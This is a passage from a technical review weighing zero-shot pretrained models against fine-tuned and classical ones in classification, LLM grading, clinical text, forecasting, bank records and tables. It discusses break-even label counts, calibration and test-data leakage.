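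Under distribution shift, using a larger model helped more than fine-tuning a smaller one. The 4B model without fine-tuning was 16 points more accurate than the 0.6B model fine-tuned on 2,000 examples. A team that compares its small fine-tuned classifier with a large commercial model is also comparing model sizes, so it can't learn much from the result about how fine-tuning would affect the large model.

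The choice of labels also mattered. Fine-tuning raised the 0.6B model's accuracy on the bank messages only from 18.4% to 19.2%. Saeed and colleagues had deliberately left customer-intent data out of the training mixture. The mixture in the earlier work they reproduce included such data, and accuracy on the same messages rose from 22% to 55%.

### Grades from a different kind of grader

The clearest recent evidence for zero-shot use comes from models that grade other models' answers. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) asked models to grade answers in English, Spanish and Basque from 1 to 5 against a written rubric. They fine-tuned two sizes of Latxa, a version of Meta's Llama adapted to Basque, on 100,000 graded answers in each language. Language models had written and graded these answers.

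They then used two test sets, RECON and FLASK. RECON was made much like the training data, with a language model writing answers to deserve each mark. In FLASK, people gave the marks. The table shows the correlation between the model's marks and the reference marks, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and spacing and 0 is no linear relationship.

| Model and test set | English, before → after fine-tuning | Spanish, before → after | Basque, before → after |
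|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, RECON | 0.526 → 0.841 | 0.501 → 0.723 | 0.460 → 0.735 |
| 8B, FLASK | 0.301 → 0.393 | 0.193 → 0.258 | 0.213 → 0.308 |
| 70B, RECON | 0.803 → 0.900 | 0.705 → 0.856 | 0.750 → 0.831 |
| 70B, FLASK | 0.594 → 0.440 | 0.476 → 0.350 | 0.424 → 0.336 |

Measured against the human marks, fine-tuning improved the 8B model and worsened the 70B model in all three languages. In terms of the linear example, the original error b² was larger than the shift error δ² in the labels for the 8B model, but smaller for the 70B model. There were so many labels that sampling error can explain little of the 70B model's decline. A second set of results in the same paper gives lower zero-shot scores for the 70B model (0.524, 0.421 and 0.372). Compared with these scores, fine-tuning still made the model worse, but by less.

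Zubiaga and colleagues found that the 70B model gave more top marks after each pass through the training data. It may have learned to apply the rubric as the training data did rather than as the human graders did, which would be a change of labelling rule. Its agreement with the human graders improved slightly on conciseness and readability but fell on factual accuracy and logical correctness.

Mean squared error gives less consistent results than correlation because it also counts marks that are consistently too high or too low. Fine-tuning raised the 8B model's error on the English FLASK marks from 3.16 to 3.84, although its correlation improved. An error of 3.84 is very poor, since a grader that always answered 3 could not exceed 4. In Basque, the 70B model's error fell from 2.50 to 2.08, but its correlation got worse. Correlation is enough for a team that only needs to rank answers, but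 a team that uses the marks themselves needs both measures.

On RECON in English, a fine-tuned 8B model reached a correlation of 0.836, close to the 0.844 that OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 reached zero-shot. On FLASK, GPT-5.2 scored 0.684, well above every fine-tuned model in the table. A team that validated on data like RECON would see no reason to pay for the larger model.

### One set of categories at two sites

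Labels from another site can transfer well if people at both sites use the same categories in the same way. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted patients' online inquiries into eight types, such as prescription renewal and interpretation of test results. They fine-tuned MacBERT, a Chinese text model with 0.1 billion parameters, on 3,851 labelled inquiries from one hospital in Guangdong. They compared it with two zero-shot models of 7 billion parameters, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 and the medical HuatuoGPT-II.

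At the first hospital, the fine-tuned MacBERT had an F1 score of 0.680, weighted by how common each type was, and the zero-shot models scored 0.585 and 0.595. Xu and colleagues also tested all three on 497 inquiries from a national consultation platform, where MacBERT's score fell to 0.582 and the zero-shot models' scores fell to about 0.39. The paper's abstract gives different figures for this second test, including a much lower score for HuatuoGPT-II, but MacBERT leads in both versions.

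Both zero-shot models lost about twice as many points as MacBERT on the new platform, although neither had trained on the first hospital's labels. The platform's inquiries were worded differently and had a different mix of categories. Its users more often wanted a first consultation, and fewer were managing a long-term illness.

The zero-shot models had less information than the annotators who labeled the data. The annotators followed written definitions, including rules for inquiries with more than one purpose, while the models' prompt contained only the names of the eight categories. A patient who asks how to move a leg after surgery could need either follow-up care or rehabilitation advice, and the category names do not show which. A better prompt or a larger model might therefore close some of the gap, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge for prompts that include examples.

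In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026) used 11 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to find mentions of 109 concepts, such as guilt or delusions, in Spanish-language psychiatric notes. They prompted each model zero-shot and then with up to five example phrases per concept, and finally fine-tuned it on 1,477 notes from a hospital in Manizales, Colombia.

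| Way of using the model | Average F1 at the first hospital, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.20–0.60 |
| Example phrases in the prompt | 0.20–0.74 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.75–0.86 |

False alarms caused most of the zero-shot errors. One 8-billion-parameter model found 89% of the mentions, but only 13% of the mentions it reported were real. Example phrases helped nine of the 11 models, left one unchanged and made one worse. This comparison holds model size fixed, but fine-tuning used far more labelled data than the prompts did.

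At a second psychiatric hospital, every fine-tuned model scored higher than the same model used zero-shot. Scores generally dropped less from the first hospital to the second for larger models. Fine-tuned Llama 3 fell from 0.83 to 0.70 at 8 billion parameters, but only from 0.81 to 0.77 at 70 billion. Qwen2.5 fell from 0.81 to 0.65 at 7 billion and from 0.87 to 0.79 at 32 billion. The two Llama models were almost equally accurate at the first hospital, so validation there would not have shown that the larger one was the safer choice.

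This result is compatible with the one on grading, where fine-tuning hurt the larger model, because the two studies labeled their data differently. The same team of clinicians annotated the notes from both hospitals under the same rules, whereas in the grading study a language model produced the training marks and people produced the test marks. Both psychiatric hospitals are also in Colombia, and clinical Spanish may differ more between countries than between these two hospitals.

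Fine-tuning taught the models some of the hospitals' vocabulary from very few examples. Four concepts gained more than 0.7 in F1 on average over the zero-shot models. Most of these appeared no more than 15 times in the training notes, but clinicians nearly always used the same words for them. Concepts with many wordings improved much less. On a local abbreviation for electroconvulsive therapy, fine-tuning lowered F1 by 0.3 on average, although the training notes contained the abbreviation.

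Incomplete labels can remove most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Frydman-Gani and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 1,223 artificial notes, so that they could publish it without exposing patients' data. The notes often mentioned concepts they had not asked for, and the first set of labels missed these. The model scored only 0.49 with those labels, and 0.79 after an existing pattern-matching program filled in missing ones. The later version still did moderately well at the second hospital.

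### Conventions that a prompt leaves out

In some tasks, a model can hardly guess the expected style of answer from the instructions. Bissa, Vyas and Jain (2026), in *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction*, gave models a screenshot, a description of a person and that person's intention, and asked for the person's reasoning. The reference answers came from online shoppers who had explained their actions and from people who had reviewed phone apps. The shoppers' explanations could be as short as "check cart".

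The score measures how close a model's answer is in meaning to the recorded answer, with a maximum of 1. Bissa and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which were among the strongest general models when the study appeared, and fine-tuned two smaller models with LoRA.

| Model | Shoppers | App reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, zero-shot | 0.343 | 0.485 |
| GPT-5.5, zero-shot | 0.405 | 0.499 |
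| Qwen3-VL 8B, fine-tuned on shoppers only | 0.735 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, fine-tuned on both | 0.800 | 0.779 |
| Gemma 4 26B, fine-tuned on both | 0.380 | 0.455 |

Over the whole test set, the 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on both sources scored 0.783, compared with 0.459 and 0.482 for the zero-shot models. The version fine-tuned only on shoppers is a better test of distribution shift. It was far ahead of the zero-shot models on shoppers but slightly behind both on app reviewers. It had learned how shoppers explain themselves from about 4,000 labels, which didn't help with app reviewers.

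The large zero-shot gap may partly reflect differences in style, so it does not show that the general models misunderstood the screens. Their prompts contained no example answers, and Bissa and colleagues did not try to improve the wording. A handful of examples might have conveyed much of the style. The researchers also split the data by screen instead of by person, and the shopper data came from only 52 people, so the fine-tuned models had probably been trained on other explanations by the same shoppers. All three researchers work for the company that owns the dataset, which is not public.

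Gemma's result shows that a suitable labelled set does not guarantee a gain. Bissa and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier training to draft an answer before giving it was hard to override; in 4% of cases, it never got beyond drafting. The training settings could also explain the result. Gemma trained on batches eight times as large as Qwen's, with the same learning rate and the same three passes through the data, so its weights were updated far fewer times. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the training settings.

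### How many labels it takes to overtake a zero-shot model

Iqbal and colleagues measured break-even sizes for five kinds of text. They compared Jev, a commercial decision model released in September 2026 and used zero-shot, with two fitted models. One was DeBERTa, a text encoder to which they added a new classifier, and the other was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model fine-tuned with a form of LoRA. The table gives the range of training-set sizes in which each fitted model first clearly beat Jev.

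| Task | Classes | Jev's F1 | Labels needed, DeBERTa | Labels needed, fine-tuned Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 0.514 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Sentiment of financial news | 3 | 0.752 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| Type of question | 6 | 0.922 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| Requests to a home assistant | 64 | 0.908 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| Requests to a general assistant | 150 | 0.978 | Not reached with 14,939 | 500–2,500, by a narrow margin |

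The break-even formula gives a larger number of labels when the zero-shot error is small or when the fine-tuned model has more to learn. Both conditions hold for the tasks with many classes, and five datasets are too few to separate their effects. On hate speech, the hardest task for Jev, even a simple word-count model overtook it with 500 to 1,000 labels.

A model that can already read the options needs many fewer labels. With 100 labels for the 150-class task, DeBERTa was 76 points behind Jev, while the fine-tuned Qwen model was 2.6 points behind. At least 50 of the classes had no labeled example. DeBERTa's new classifier had no other information about those classes, but Qwen could use their names and descriptions.

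These figures favour the fitted models because the labels and the test data came from the same collections, with no shift between them. Iqbal and colleagues also made the two assistant tasks easier for every model by offering only 18 to 22 options for each request, always including the right one. They used a full development set to choose training settings. When they instead set aside a fifth of each label budget for this, DeBERTa's ranges stayed the same, but the Qwen model only drew level with Jev on the 150-class task.

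### Calibration and changed label frequencies

Many systems act on a model's confidence, for example by sending doubtful messages to a person. Such a system needs good calibration as well as accuracy. In a calibrated model, answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. Researchers usually group answers by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |acc_b − conf_b|,

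where n_b is the number of answers in group b, n is the total number, and acc_b and conf_b are the group's accuracy and average confidence.

Fine-tuning can improve calibration under shift without improving accuracy. In Saeed and colleagues' experiment, it cut the 4B model's average expected calibration error (ECE) on shifted data from 0.182 to 0.126, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. Temperature scaling then reduced ECE to 0.078. It divides the model's scores by a constant, chosen on labelled validation data, before converting them to probabilities, which changes the model's confidence but not its top-ranked answer. For the 0.6B model, fine-tuning lowered ECE from 0.289 to 0.126, and scaling lowered it to 0.087. The experiment did not apply scaling to the models without fine-tuning, so it does not show how much scaling alone would have reduced the error.

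Better calibration did not make the small model useful on every task. On the bank messages, its ECE fell from 0.472 to 0.108, but it was still wrong about four times in five. On those messages and a set of financial tweets, 30% to 60% of the answers in its most confident 5% were wrong, so no confidence threshold could have picked out a large set of reliable answers.

Iqbal and colleagues studied calibration under label shift, which they simulated by resampling their test data. They gave each model a confidence threshold at which it normally answered about 80% of cases. On financial news, 20.5% of Jev's accepted answers were wrong before the shift, compared with 7.9% of DeBERTa's. Moderate shifts raised Jev's figure to 20.9% on average and changed DeBERTa's by no more than 0.3 percentage points. The original gap between the models was therefore much larger than the effect of these shifts.

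On financial news, Jev's calibration worsened by 1.7 points more than DeBERTa's in the main test, which used 50 simulated sets of class frequencies. Over 2,000 sets, the average difference was only 0.4 points. Under stronger shifts, Jev's calibration error grew more than DeBERTa's on all five datasets, but a trained word-count model did worse than Jev on two of them. These results do not show that zero-shot models are generally more sensitive to label shift. Averages can also hide serious failures. One simulated shift raised the error rate among Jev's accepted answers on hate speech by 22 points.

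A team can look for a change in class frequency without labels by comparing how often the model predicts each class now with how often it did before. In Saeed and colleagues' study, a test of this kind detected 95–99% of such changes that detectors based on confidence or on the texts themselves had missed.

The team can then adjust the probabilities, again without labels. Iqbal and colleagues used this procedure:

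1. Average the model's predicted probabilities over texts from before the shift, to find the class frequencies that the model implicitly assumes.
2. Do the same for the new texts, as an estimate of the new frequencies.
3. Multiply each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Average the corrected probabilities to get a better estimate of the new frequencies, and repeat from step 3 until the estimates settle.

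On hate speech, the correction lowered Jev's average expected calibration error (ECE) under shift only from 0.271 to 0.254. When Iqbal and colleagues first recalibrated Jev on 1,921 labelled posts and then applied the same correction, the error fell to 0.071. Most of Jev's miscalibration on this task did not come from the shift, and recalibrating on labelled data could reduce it without changing the model's weights.

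## Forecasting and bank records: how much local data overtakes a zero-shot model

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as hourly electricity demand or monthly sales. It needs no annotators, because each value is the correct answer to a forecast made from the values before it. A team with enough history can therefore fit its own forecasting model at low cost. The break-even size is an amount of history instead of a number of labels.

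### How a zero-shot forecaster uses local data

A pretrained forecaster takes the last L values of a series and predicts the next H:

(ŷ_{t+1}, …, ŷ_{t+H}) = f_θ(y_{t−L+1}, …, y_t).

The weights θ come from pretraining on many other series and stay fixed. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) reviews how current models predict. Most cut the history into short stretches called patches and turn each patch into a vector. Amazon's Chronos 2 adds blank patches for the future and fills them in together. Google's TimesFM predicts the next patch, adds it to the history and repeats, so an early mistake can affect later predictions.

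Many of these models predict several quantiles of the future value instead of a single number. If the outcome is y and the prediction for quantile q is ŷ, training minimises

(q − 1[y < ŷ])(y − ŷ),

where 1[y < ŷ] is 1 if the prediction was too high and 0 otherwise. For q = 0.9, a prediction that is 10 too low costs 9 and one that is 10 too high costs 1. The model therefore learns to name a value that the outcome exceeds about 10% of the time.

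The history given to a zero-shot model as input is local data, even though it doesn't change the model's weights. If a shop sells twice as much on Saturdays, eight weeks of sales show the pattern eight times, and the model can continue it without having trained on that shop's data. A classical method would use the same eight weeks to estimate its parameters.

### Break-even sizes on 30 datasets

Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, compared six versions of three pretrained forecasters (Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama) with four cheaper methods:

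- **Seasonal naive** repeats the last full cycle, such as the last day or year.
- **ETS** (exponential smoothing) averages past values, giving recent ones more weight.
- **ARIMA** predicts each value from the preceding values and the preceding forecast errors.
- **XGBoost** combines many decision trees that use past values and the position in the calendar.

They used the first 60% of each series for training and tested on the last 20%. They fitted each classical method to the most recent 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training part, and defined the break-even size as

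n* = min{n : Error(classical, n) ≤ Error(zero-shot)}.

The two errors come from the best method of each kind on that dataset. The fitted model is a separate classical method, not a fine-tuned version of the forecaster. The error measure, MASE, divides a model's average absolute error by that of the seasonal naive method on the training data.

On 16 of the 30 datasets, no classical method caught up with the zero-shot models at any training size. On six, a classical method overtook them with 5% of the training data or less (21 to 6,324 values). On the other eight, a classical method needed 20% or more (24 to 22,177 values). On two of those eight, the zero-shot models were ahead again once the classical methods had all the data, so zero-shot models beat fully trained classical methods on 18 datasets in total. The table shows seven examples.

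| Dataset | Training values | Zero-shot MASE | Best classical MASE, all data | n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian counts, hourly | 13,355 | 0.381 | 1.291 (XGBoost) | Never |
| Flu-like illness, weekly | 579 | 1.767 | 2.760 (ETS) | Never |
| US births, daily | 4,383 | 1.645 | 1.652 (ARIMA) | Never |
| Exchange rates, daily | 4,552 | 1.742 | 1.615 (seasonal naive) | 91 |
| Wind farms, every minute | 316,224 | 0.269 | 0.230 (ARIMA) | 6,324 |
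| Hospital, monthly | 50 | 1.218 | 0.831 (ETS) | 25 |
| Sunspots, daily | 44,354 | 0.661 | 0.683 (XGBoost) | 22,177, later reversed |

Some of these values of n* are too high. To save time, Jerome and Simon fitted ARIMA and ETS to at most the latest 200 training values. On the wind-farm data, ARIMA therefore gave the same forecasts with 2% of the training data as with all of it, so the real break-even size is 200 or less. The classical methods also needed at least 15 values and one full season. On 10 of the 14 datasets with a break-even point, one of these methods won at the first size that met this minimum.

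Other choices helped the zero-shot models. ARIMA and ETS could represent cycles of at most 24 steps, but a daily cycle takes 96 steps in 15-minute data and 48 in half-hourly data. Two 15-minute datasets from electricity transformers and a half-hourly one of Australian electricity demand are among the 16 on which classical methods never caught up, though better classical models might have.

Every model could also use the history just before each forecast, even when the classical methods had trained on little of it. On the pedestrian counts, the 2% sample contained 267 hours, while Chronos-Bolt could use the previous 2,048 hours. The study therefore measures how many values a classical method needs to estimate its parameters when a long history is available. For a shop that opened 24 weeks ago, a pretrained forecaster would have only 24 weeks of history and might do worse than it did here.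 Jerome and Simon left testing this for later.

### Predicting the break-even size

Jerome and Simon also looked for a way to predict the result without a trial. They gave a random forest, another method based on decision trees, four features of each series: its length, the strength of its seasonal pattern, its noise and how strongly its values correlate with earlier ones. The forest put 40.0% of the datasets in the right category (never, early or late), fewer than the 53.3% that always answering "never" would have got right.

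The six series with early break-even points were mostly smooth, with small changes from one value to the next. Simple extrapolation works well on such series after only a few observations. Jerome and Simon had expected classical methods to catch up early on noisy series instead, because pretraining helps little when most changes are unpredictable. They found the link between smoothness and early break-even in the same 30 datasets that contradicted their first guess, so it needs a test on new ones.

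Jerome and Simon's one practical rule is to start with a zero-shot model when a series has fewer than 700 training values and a seasonal strength of at least 0.05. Seasonal strength is roughly the share of variation that a repeating pattern explains once the trend is removed. Ten datasets meet both conditions. With less than 20% of the training data, classical methods lost on four of them and could not be fitted on the other six, which were too short. With more data, classical methods overtook the zero-shot model on five of the ten, though it was ahead again at the end on one of these. The rule is therefore mainly advice for when there is too little history to use classical methods. For all other series, Jerome and Simon recommend a pilot that fits the classical methods to 5–10% of the data.

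### Fine-tuning the forecasters

Fine-tuning the pretrained forecasters themselves rarely helped much. With all the training data, LoRA lowered the error on 16 of the 30 datasets, but the median improvement was only 0.6%. It lowered the error by more than 5% on three datasets and raised it by more than 5% on 11. The error rose most on short series, by 52% on a weekly series with 227 training values and by 51% on a monthly one with 46.

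Full fine-tuning beat zero-shot forecasting on nine datasets but sometimes failed badly. When Jerome and Simon limited the training data to 5% or less, the largest Moirai model had an error (MASE) of 20.1 to 26.0 on the Hospital data, against 1.22 for the best zero-shot model. Their procedure gave a fine-tuned model at least two full seasons, so those runs adjusted 311 million weights using about 24 monthly values. Jerome and Simon used fixed settings and held back no data to decide when to stop training. A team that compared the fine-tuned model with the original on recent values would probably have noticed such a large failure and kept the original.

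Laglil and colleagues appear to disagree, writing in their abstract that fine-tuning "consistently improves forecasting accuracy over the zero-shot baseline". They fine-tuned Chronos 2, which has 120 million parameters, and IBM's much smaller TTM-R3 on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 23 datasets. The table gives the models' average quantile loss relative to the seasonal naive method; lower is better.

| Size of dataset | Chronos 2, zero-shot | Chronos 2, LoRA, 20% of data | Chronos 2, LoRA, all data | Chronos 2, full fine-tuning | TTM-R3, zero-shot | TTM-R3, full fine-tuning |
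|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.423 | 0.471 | 0.477 | 0.577 | 0.494 | 0.492 |
| Medium | 0.364 | 0.394 | 0.357 | 0.387 | 0.391 | 0.391 |
| Large | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.301 | 0.322 | 0.355 | 0.350 |

Every form of fine-tuning made Chronos 2 worse on small datasets. On medium and large ones, LoRA with all the data improved it by 2–3%, but full fine-tuning still made it worse. These results are much closer to Jerome and Simon's than the abstract suggests.

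The more favourable conclusion depends on how one counts wins and which error measure one uses. Laglil and colleagues split the results into 15 combinations of domain and forecast length, and at least one of the three fine-tuning methods beat zero-shot Chronos 2 in ten of them. But a team has to choose one method before it knows the test results. LoRA with all the data won in eight combinations, tied in one and lost in six, while full fine-tuning won in three. By mean absolute percentage error, LoRA with all the data made Chronos 2 worse in all three size groups.

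Data size explains part of the remaining difference. Laglil and colleagues' version of the Hospital dataset has 64,428 observations from many monthly series, while Jerome and Simon averaged up to 50 of those series into one and trained on 50 months of it. With the larger collection, LoRA lowered Chronos 2's loss from 0.360 to 0.341 on healthcare data, which also includes births and COVID deaths.

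Forecast length explains less of the gain from fine-tuning. Chronos 2's largest gains, of about 5%, came on medium-length transport forecasts and short healthcare ones. On long forecasts, the best fine-tuning method gained at most 2.5%, although Laglil and colleagues write that fine-tuning helps long forecasts in particular.

The training settings probably matter more. Laglil and colleagues allowed up to 4,000 updates on every dataset, whether it had 103 weekly time steps or 52 million observations. They acknowledge that this may have caused overfitting on the smaller datasets. Jerome and Simon stopped at 300 updates or fewer, and forecasts for short series still got worse, so shorter training alone may not prevent this.

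A small model trained from scratch can also forecast as accurately as a much larger fine-tuned one. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared the two on two years of daily electricity consumption from one home. When forecasting 128 days from the previous 128, SAMFormer, a network with fewer than 50,000 parameters, had an average error of 4.28, compared with 4.49 for fine-tuned TimesFM, which has about 500 million.

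Karaouli and colleagues conclude that small dedicated models can be the better choice for data like these, but their zero-shot results complicate that conclusion. For the same history and forecast lengths, they list an error of 4.63 for TimesFM and 3.78 for TiRex, a pretrained forecaster with 35 million parameters. If those figures come from the same test period, fine-tuning reduced TimesFM's error by 3%, while switching to zero-shot TiRex would have reduced it by about 18%. The evidence is limited in any case, because two years contain fewer than three separate stretches of 256 days, all from one household.

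### Leaked test data and live benchmarks

Overlap between pretraining and test data inflates the measured accuracy of zero-shot forecasts. It may also reduce the measured benefit of fine-tuning, because a model has less to learn from data it has already seen. Laglil and colleagues note that both of their models were pretrained on part of GIFT-Eval's training data.

Overlap between pretraining and test data is hard to find because datasets circulate under several names. Meyer and colleagues traced the training data of 22 forecasters and found the same electricity records listed as "Electricity", "ECL" and "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014". They cite cases in which leaked data improved test scores by more than 50%. Lag-Llama's developers used the Australian electricity data for pretraining, while the Chronos team kept them for zero-shot tests. A Chronos-Bolt model gave the best zero-shot result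 on those data in Jerome and Simon's study, so that win may be free of leakage.

Information can also leak from one series to another. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid, in which a model forecast metro ridership without training on any metro data. Its average error was 439 when its training data for buses, roads and trains stopped before the test period, and 248 when that data ran to the end of the test period. Weather and holidays affect both bus and metro passengers, so the model had in effect learned something about the days it was supposed to predict.

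Meyer and colleagues then tested whether a small amount of such data makes a difference. They trained a small network on 484 series and had it forecast the S&P 500 share index during the crash of early 2020. Only seven of the series were share indices, none of them the S&P 500. Extending those seven through 2020 lowered the average error from about 217 to 190 up to 1 May, and the model with the extra data was more accurate in eight of ten runs. After that date the two versions were equally accurate.

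They conclude that a fair test needs data recorded after the training data of every compared model ends. Live benchmarks meet this condition by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. In *LiveHouse-TS*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran eight pretrained forecasters and four classical methods for a month in mid-2026 and reported results for ten datasets, including river flow, air quality and Wikipedia page views. The table shows six of the 12 methods with their average ranks among all 12, where 1 is best. The first column ranks single-value forecasts and the second ranks predicted probabilities.

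| Method | Rank, single values | Rank, probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |
| ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Seasonal naive | 9.00 | 10.00 |

Most pretrained models still did better than the classical methods, so leakage cannot explain all of their earlier success. But TimesFM-2.5 ranked below ARIMA on probabilistic forecasts, and Toto-1.0 ranked below the seasonal naive method on single-value forecasts.

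The models also ranked differently than on older benchmarks. Chronos-2 came first for probabilistic forecasts on three benchmarks with fixed test data, but near the bottom of the pretrained models here. A month on ten datasets is too short to establish a new ranking. A different model led each of four consecutive weekly rankings, and Moirai-2.0, the best over the month, led none of them. Wen and colleagues tested no fine-tuned forecasters, so we cannot tell from their results whether fine-tuning would have helped on new data.

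The statistician Rob Hyndman, who co-wrote a standard forecasting textbook, reviewed the evidence on pretrained models in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (Hyndman, August 2026). He accepts that these models have changed how organisations produce forecasts, because one model can serve many series without separate fitting, but on accuracy he sees "not yet a demonstrated shift". His main objection, which follows a 2024 critique by Christoph Bergmeir, is that studies often compare the new models with poorly tuned statistical methods or leave out the strong ones.

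This objection partly applies to Jerome and Simon's study. They didn't tune the classical methods or average several of them, and Hyndman counts simple combinations among the strong alternatives. But they compared the zero-shot models with whichever classical method did best on each test set, which a team could not know in advance.

Hyndman advises organisations to test on their own data by forecasting from a series of past dates, using only what they knew at each date. For a pretrained model, those dates should also come after the period covered by its training data. Otherwise, the kind of leakage seen in Madrid can improve the model's results even on private sales figures.

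### The VN1 sales competition

Competitions with hidden outcomes are another protection against leakage, but only for forecasts that people submit before the outcomes are known. The VN1 Forecasting Accuracy Challenge ran from 12 September to 17 October 2024. Contestants predicted 13 weeks of sales for products in the warehouses of several companies. The score was

(Σ|error| + |Σ error|) / Σ actual sales,

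which penalises both individual mistakes and a forecast that is too high or too low overall. If actual sales are 1,000 units, the individual errors add up to 400 and the total forecast is 60 units too high, the score is 0.46.

| Forecast | Score | Entered in the contest? |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Base, fine-tuned | 0.4629 | No |
| Official first place | 0.4637 | Yes |
| TimeGPT, zero-shot | 0.4651 | No |
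| Official second place | 0.4657 | Yes |
| Official third place | 0.4758 | Yes |

Neither TimeGPT nor Moirai took part in the VN1 competition, though people have reported them as finishing first and second. Nixtla, which makes TimeGPT, produced the zero-shot result. Its *VN1 Forecasting Competition* explains that the rules required open-source solutions, which excluded TimeGPT, and that TimeGPT's score "would have placed 2nd". Xiaobin Zhang reports the fine-tuned result in *Achieving 1st Place in the VN1 Forecasting Competition with Fine-Tuned Moirai Model*, claiming to have outperformed all competitors but listing the official winner separately, one line below Moirai.

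Both comparisons were made after the contest closed, since they include its final scores. Zhang gives no date for the run itself, but the scoring code reads the actual sales. Nothing indicates that Zhang or Nixtla adjusted a model to the actual sales, but they could have tried several versions and published the best. Contestants could not do this because the outcomes were hidden from them. Zhang also writes that varying the lengths of the training examples made the forecasts more accurate, but does not say which data showed this.

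The two scores differ by 0.5% and come from different models, so they are weak evidence about the value of fine-tuning. A zero-shot Moirai score would have been more informative. Nixtla's result is still notable because it took so little work. According to the company, the five best contestants combined several models and hand-built features. To use TimeGPT, Nixtla only had to change the data format and remove the zeros before each product's first sale.

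### Bank records

Banks store customers' histories as sequences of events rather than regular measurements. In *EventGPT*, Burakov (2026) trained a model on a public dataset of 100,224 customers of one bank to predict a customer's next event. Without labels, the model then ranked customers it had not trained on by how likely they were to make their first transaction of a certain kind within the next month.

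The score is the probability that the very next event is of that kind. It is the model's probability for the transaction's type multiplied by its probability for the subtype given that type. Burakov set the score to zero for any customer who had already made such a transaction, since a first one was no longer possible. For one kind of transaction, leaving out this rule lowered the area under the ROC curve (AUC) from 0.91 to 0.72, because the model gave higher scores to customers who made the transaction every month.

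Across five kinds of transaction, the zero-shot AUC ranged from about 0.78 to 0.92. Burakov compared these scores with those of CatBoost, a decision-tree method, trained on labels and 114 hand-built features such as recent spending. The outcomes occur in at most 0.4% of client-months, so the number of positive examples matters more than the total number of labels. With 10,000 negatives in each training set, CatBoost overtook the zero-shot score at 50 positives for one kind of transaction, 100 for three and 400 for the fifth. When Burakov drew client-months at random instead, CatBoost needed between 10,000 and 300,000 labels to overtake the zero-shot score for four of the kinds, and 300,000 were not enough for the fifth.

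This setup favours zero-shot use, because the model had pretrained on millions of unlabelled events from the same bank. Another bank could not use the model's weights, because its codes for transactions and customer attributes have different meanings. The break-even sizes therefore measure how many labels a bank's own unlabelled records can replace, not how well a model would transfer from elsewhere.

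A much simpler method, which also needs no labels, counts how often each kind of transaction follows another and multiplies the resulting probability by the customer's recent activity. Its AUC was within two standard errors of EventGPT's on three of the five kinds. Those five may understate EventGPT's advantage, since in a wider test on 74 kinds it was clearly better on 48 and clearly worse on seven.

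Next-event prediction also cannot directly score an outcome that is not recorded as an event. To predict which customers would take one of four bank products, Burakov had to train a classifier on labels. The classifier averaged an AUC of 0.787 with EventGPT's frozen features, compared with 0.808 for CatBoost with the hand-built features. Combining the two approaches and adding a few extra customer details gave 0.824.

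### Tables with a few labelled rows

Language models can classify the rows of a table without any local records if the columns have meaningful names. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) used the TabLens benchmark to compare zero-shot language models with TabPFN-3 Plus on 32 real datasets with two classes each. TabPFN is pretrained on artificial tables and takes labelled rows as input, so, like the language models, it can learn a new task without changing its weights.

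OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the best of the five language models tested without examples, averaged an AUC of 0.722, while TabPFN averaged 0.732 with 16 labelled rows. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.712 and 0.753 for the same comparison, a gap about four times as wide. On the 24 older datasets, zero-shot GPT-4o-mini scored 0.731, while TabPFN scored 0.721 with eight rows, 0.772 with 16 and 0.845 with 64. By these figures, the break-even size is between eight and 16 rows.

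The scoring method may overstate how well weak models perform. Grushina and colleagues replaced any AUC below 0.5 with one minus that value, reasoning that anyone could reverse such a ranking. But without labels, a team using a zero-shot model could not know that its ranking needed reversing.

Much of the language models' success came from the descriptions. When Grushina and colleagues replaced the column names with placeholders and removed the explanation of the task, GPT-4o-mini's AUC fell by about 0.10. On datasets generated by random neural networks, the language models did little better than chance, except on the simplest ones. Grushina and colleagues attribute this to complexity, and suggest collecting labels when a dataset's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways its rows vary, exceeds about nine. But the columns of these datasets also have no real-world meaning,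 so the threshold may not apply to a complex table with informative column names.

Zero-shot use had its clearest advantage on eight industrial datasets that included free text, such as product reviews and job descriptions. Using the text alone, GPT-4o-mini had an AUC of 0.687 with no labels. With 16 labelled rows, TabPFN reached 0.539 and CatBoost 0.543. Sixteen examples are too few to learn what the words in a review mean, while a language model has already learned most of those meanings in pretraining.

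## The 2025 antibody developability competition

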